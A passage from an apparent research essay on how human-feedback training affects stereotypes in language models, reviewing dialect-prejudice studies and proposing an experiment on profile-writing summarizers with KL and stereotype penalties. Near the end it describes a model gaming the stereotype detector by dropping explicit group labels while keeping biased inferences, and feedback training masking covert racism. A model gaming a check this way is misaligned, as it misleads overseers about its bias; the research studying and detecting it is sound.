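Studies of dialect are less encouraging. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two kinds of model trained on human feedback, the adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "ambitious", while those most strongly linked to the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy" and "aggressive".

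Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes models' racism less visible without removing it. However, comparing GPT-4 with an older model such as GPT-2 can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the models also differ in size and training data.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem by training models themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, including DPO, mostly on people's choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. They then measured how much more likely the model was to link each trait on a list with African American English than with standard English. Before this training, Llama linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. All three methods left that pattern largely intact. Associations with explicitly named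 racial groups changed more easily.

Later training also changed Llama's associations much less when the model had first learned from example answers, as most assistants do. With DPO, the average change for texts with the same meaning in both dialects was 0.175 on a logarithmic scale without this first step and 0.053 with it. Barnhart and colleagues used small models and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training more of the weights might change the associations more.

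The covariance result suggests how all three studies could be right. A rater comparing two answers can see an open stereotype and mark it down, so the reward for stating one is negative and training makes it rarer. But the rater sees only one version of the conversation, and so can't tell that the model would have answered a speaker of another dialect differently. The reward is therefore unrelated to the association with dialect, and training should do little to change it.

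Unlike either, a profile writer is rewarded for predicting the user's choices, and a group-based claim can directly increase that reward. A fall in openly sexist answers during ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that "wants simple explanations" would become rarer in Nell's profile.

### An experiment that would settle it

The test would train the same summarizer several times on the same users and change only the penalties. A reasonable version has five steps:

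1. Recruit users who state their group and how much technical detail they want. Remove their self-descriptions from their histories, and prepare a short and a long version of each history.
2. Have the untrained summarizer write a profile from each version.
3. Train copies of the summarizer with β at 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
4. Repeat all the training with a second penalty, which lowers the reward whenever a profile contains an unsupported group claim.
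5. Have auditors who don't know which model wrote each profile carry out the claim audit.

Removing self-descriptions doesn't remove every clue about the writer. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether models tuned to a demographic group keep its views when a prompt has no demographic label. It had three people read 160 social media posts and judge what the posts revealed about their writers. Some still revealed gender or marital status. The experiment needs a similar check, because a claim about a user is not a stereotype if careful readers can infer it from the history.

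If the calculations above are roughly right, unsupported group claims should become more common as β falls, and the increase should be larger for short histories than for long ones. About 140 profiles per version would be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 22 percent, but detecting a rise to only 12 percent would take thousands. Auditors should count these claims both per profile and as a share of all claims, because a shorter profile can contain fewer stereotypes just because it contains fewer claims. POPI's training cut some summaries to a tenth of their length.

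The experiment also needs a control in which the groups don't differ, such as simulated users whose preferences are unrelated to their group. If group claims still became more common during training, the cause would be something other than their predictive value.

Prediction accuracy can't replace the audit. When Chen and colleagues varied the KL penalty fivefold on POPI's dataset of explanations, accuracy stayed between 69 and 72 percent, while the average summary length fell from 198 tokens to 53 and then rose to 132. Because they ran each setting once, some of that variation may be chance, so the experiment needs several seeds.

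For the second penalty, Shapira and colleagues supply a formula. Subtract an amount λ from the reward of any profile with an unsupported group claim, where

λ = β × ln(average of e^(reward / β) with the claim ÷ average without it),

or zero if that is negative. This is the smallest change that stops training from making the claim more common. If naming the group always adds 0.046, then λ is 0.046 and the share stays at 10 percent. Doubling λ would push it down to about 4 percent at β = 0.05. Shapira and colleagues derived the formula for sycophancy and haven't tested it in training. They also warn that a model may learn to exploit the errors of whatever program detects the unwanted feature.

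When writing profiles, the model could evade the detector simply by dropping "she is a woman" and keeping "she wants simple explanations". To catch this, the experimenters would need the regression on users' true preferences, which measures how much weight the model gives the group average. They could also use probes like those of Holmov and colleagues to check whether the model still represents the user's gender internally. If the word "woman" disappeared from the profiles but the probe results and the weight on the group average stayed the same, the penalty would have changed only the wording.

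The penalty might also make profiles worse for typical users, who benefit from a correct group average when the assistant knows little else about them. Testing the profiles on held-out choices would show part of that harm. Users could judge the rest by rating the accuracy of their own profiles, as participants did with summaries of themselves in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the average rating was 4.05 out of 5. The experimenters should report these ratings separately for people like Nell, whose preferences are far from their group's average, because an overall average of 4.05 could hide a much lower one for them.
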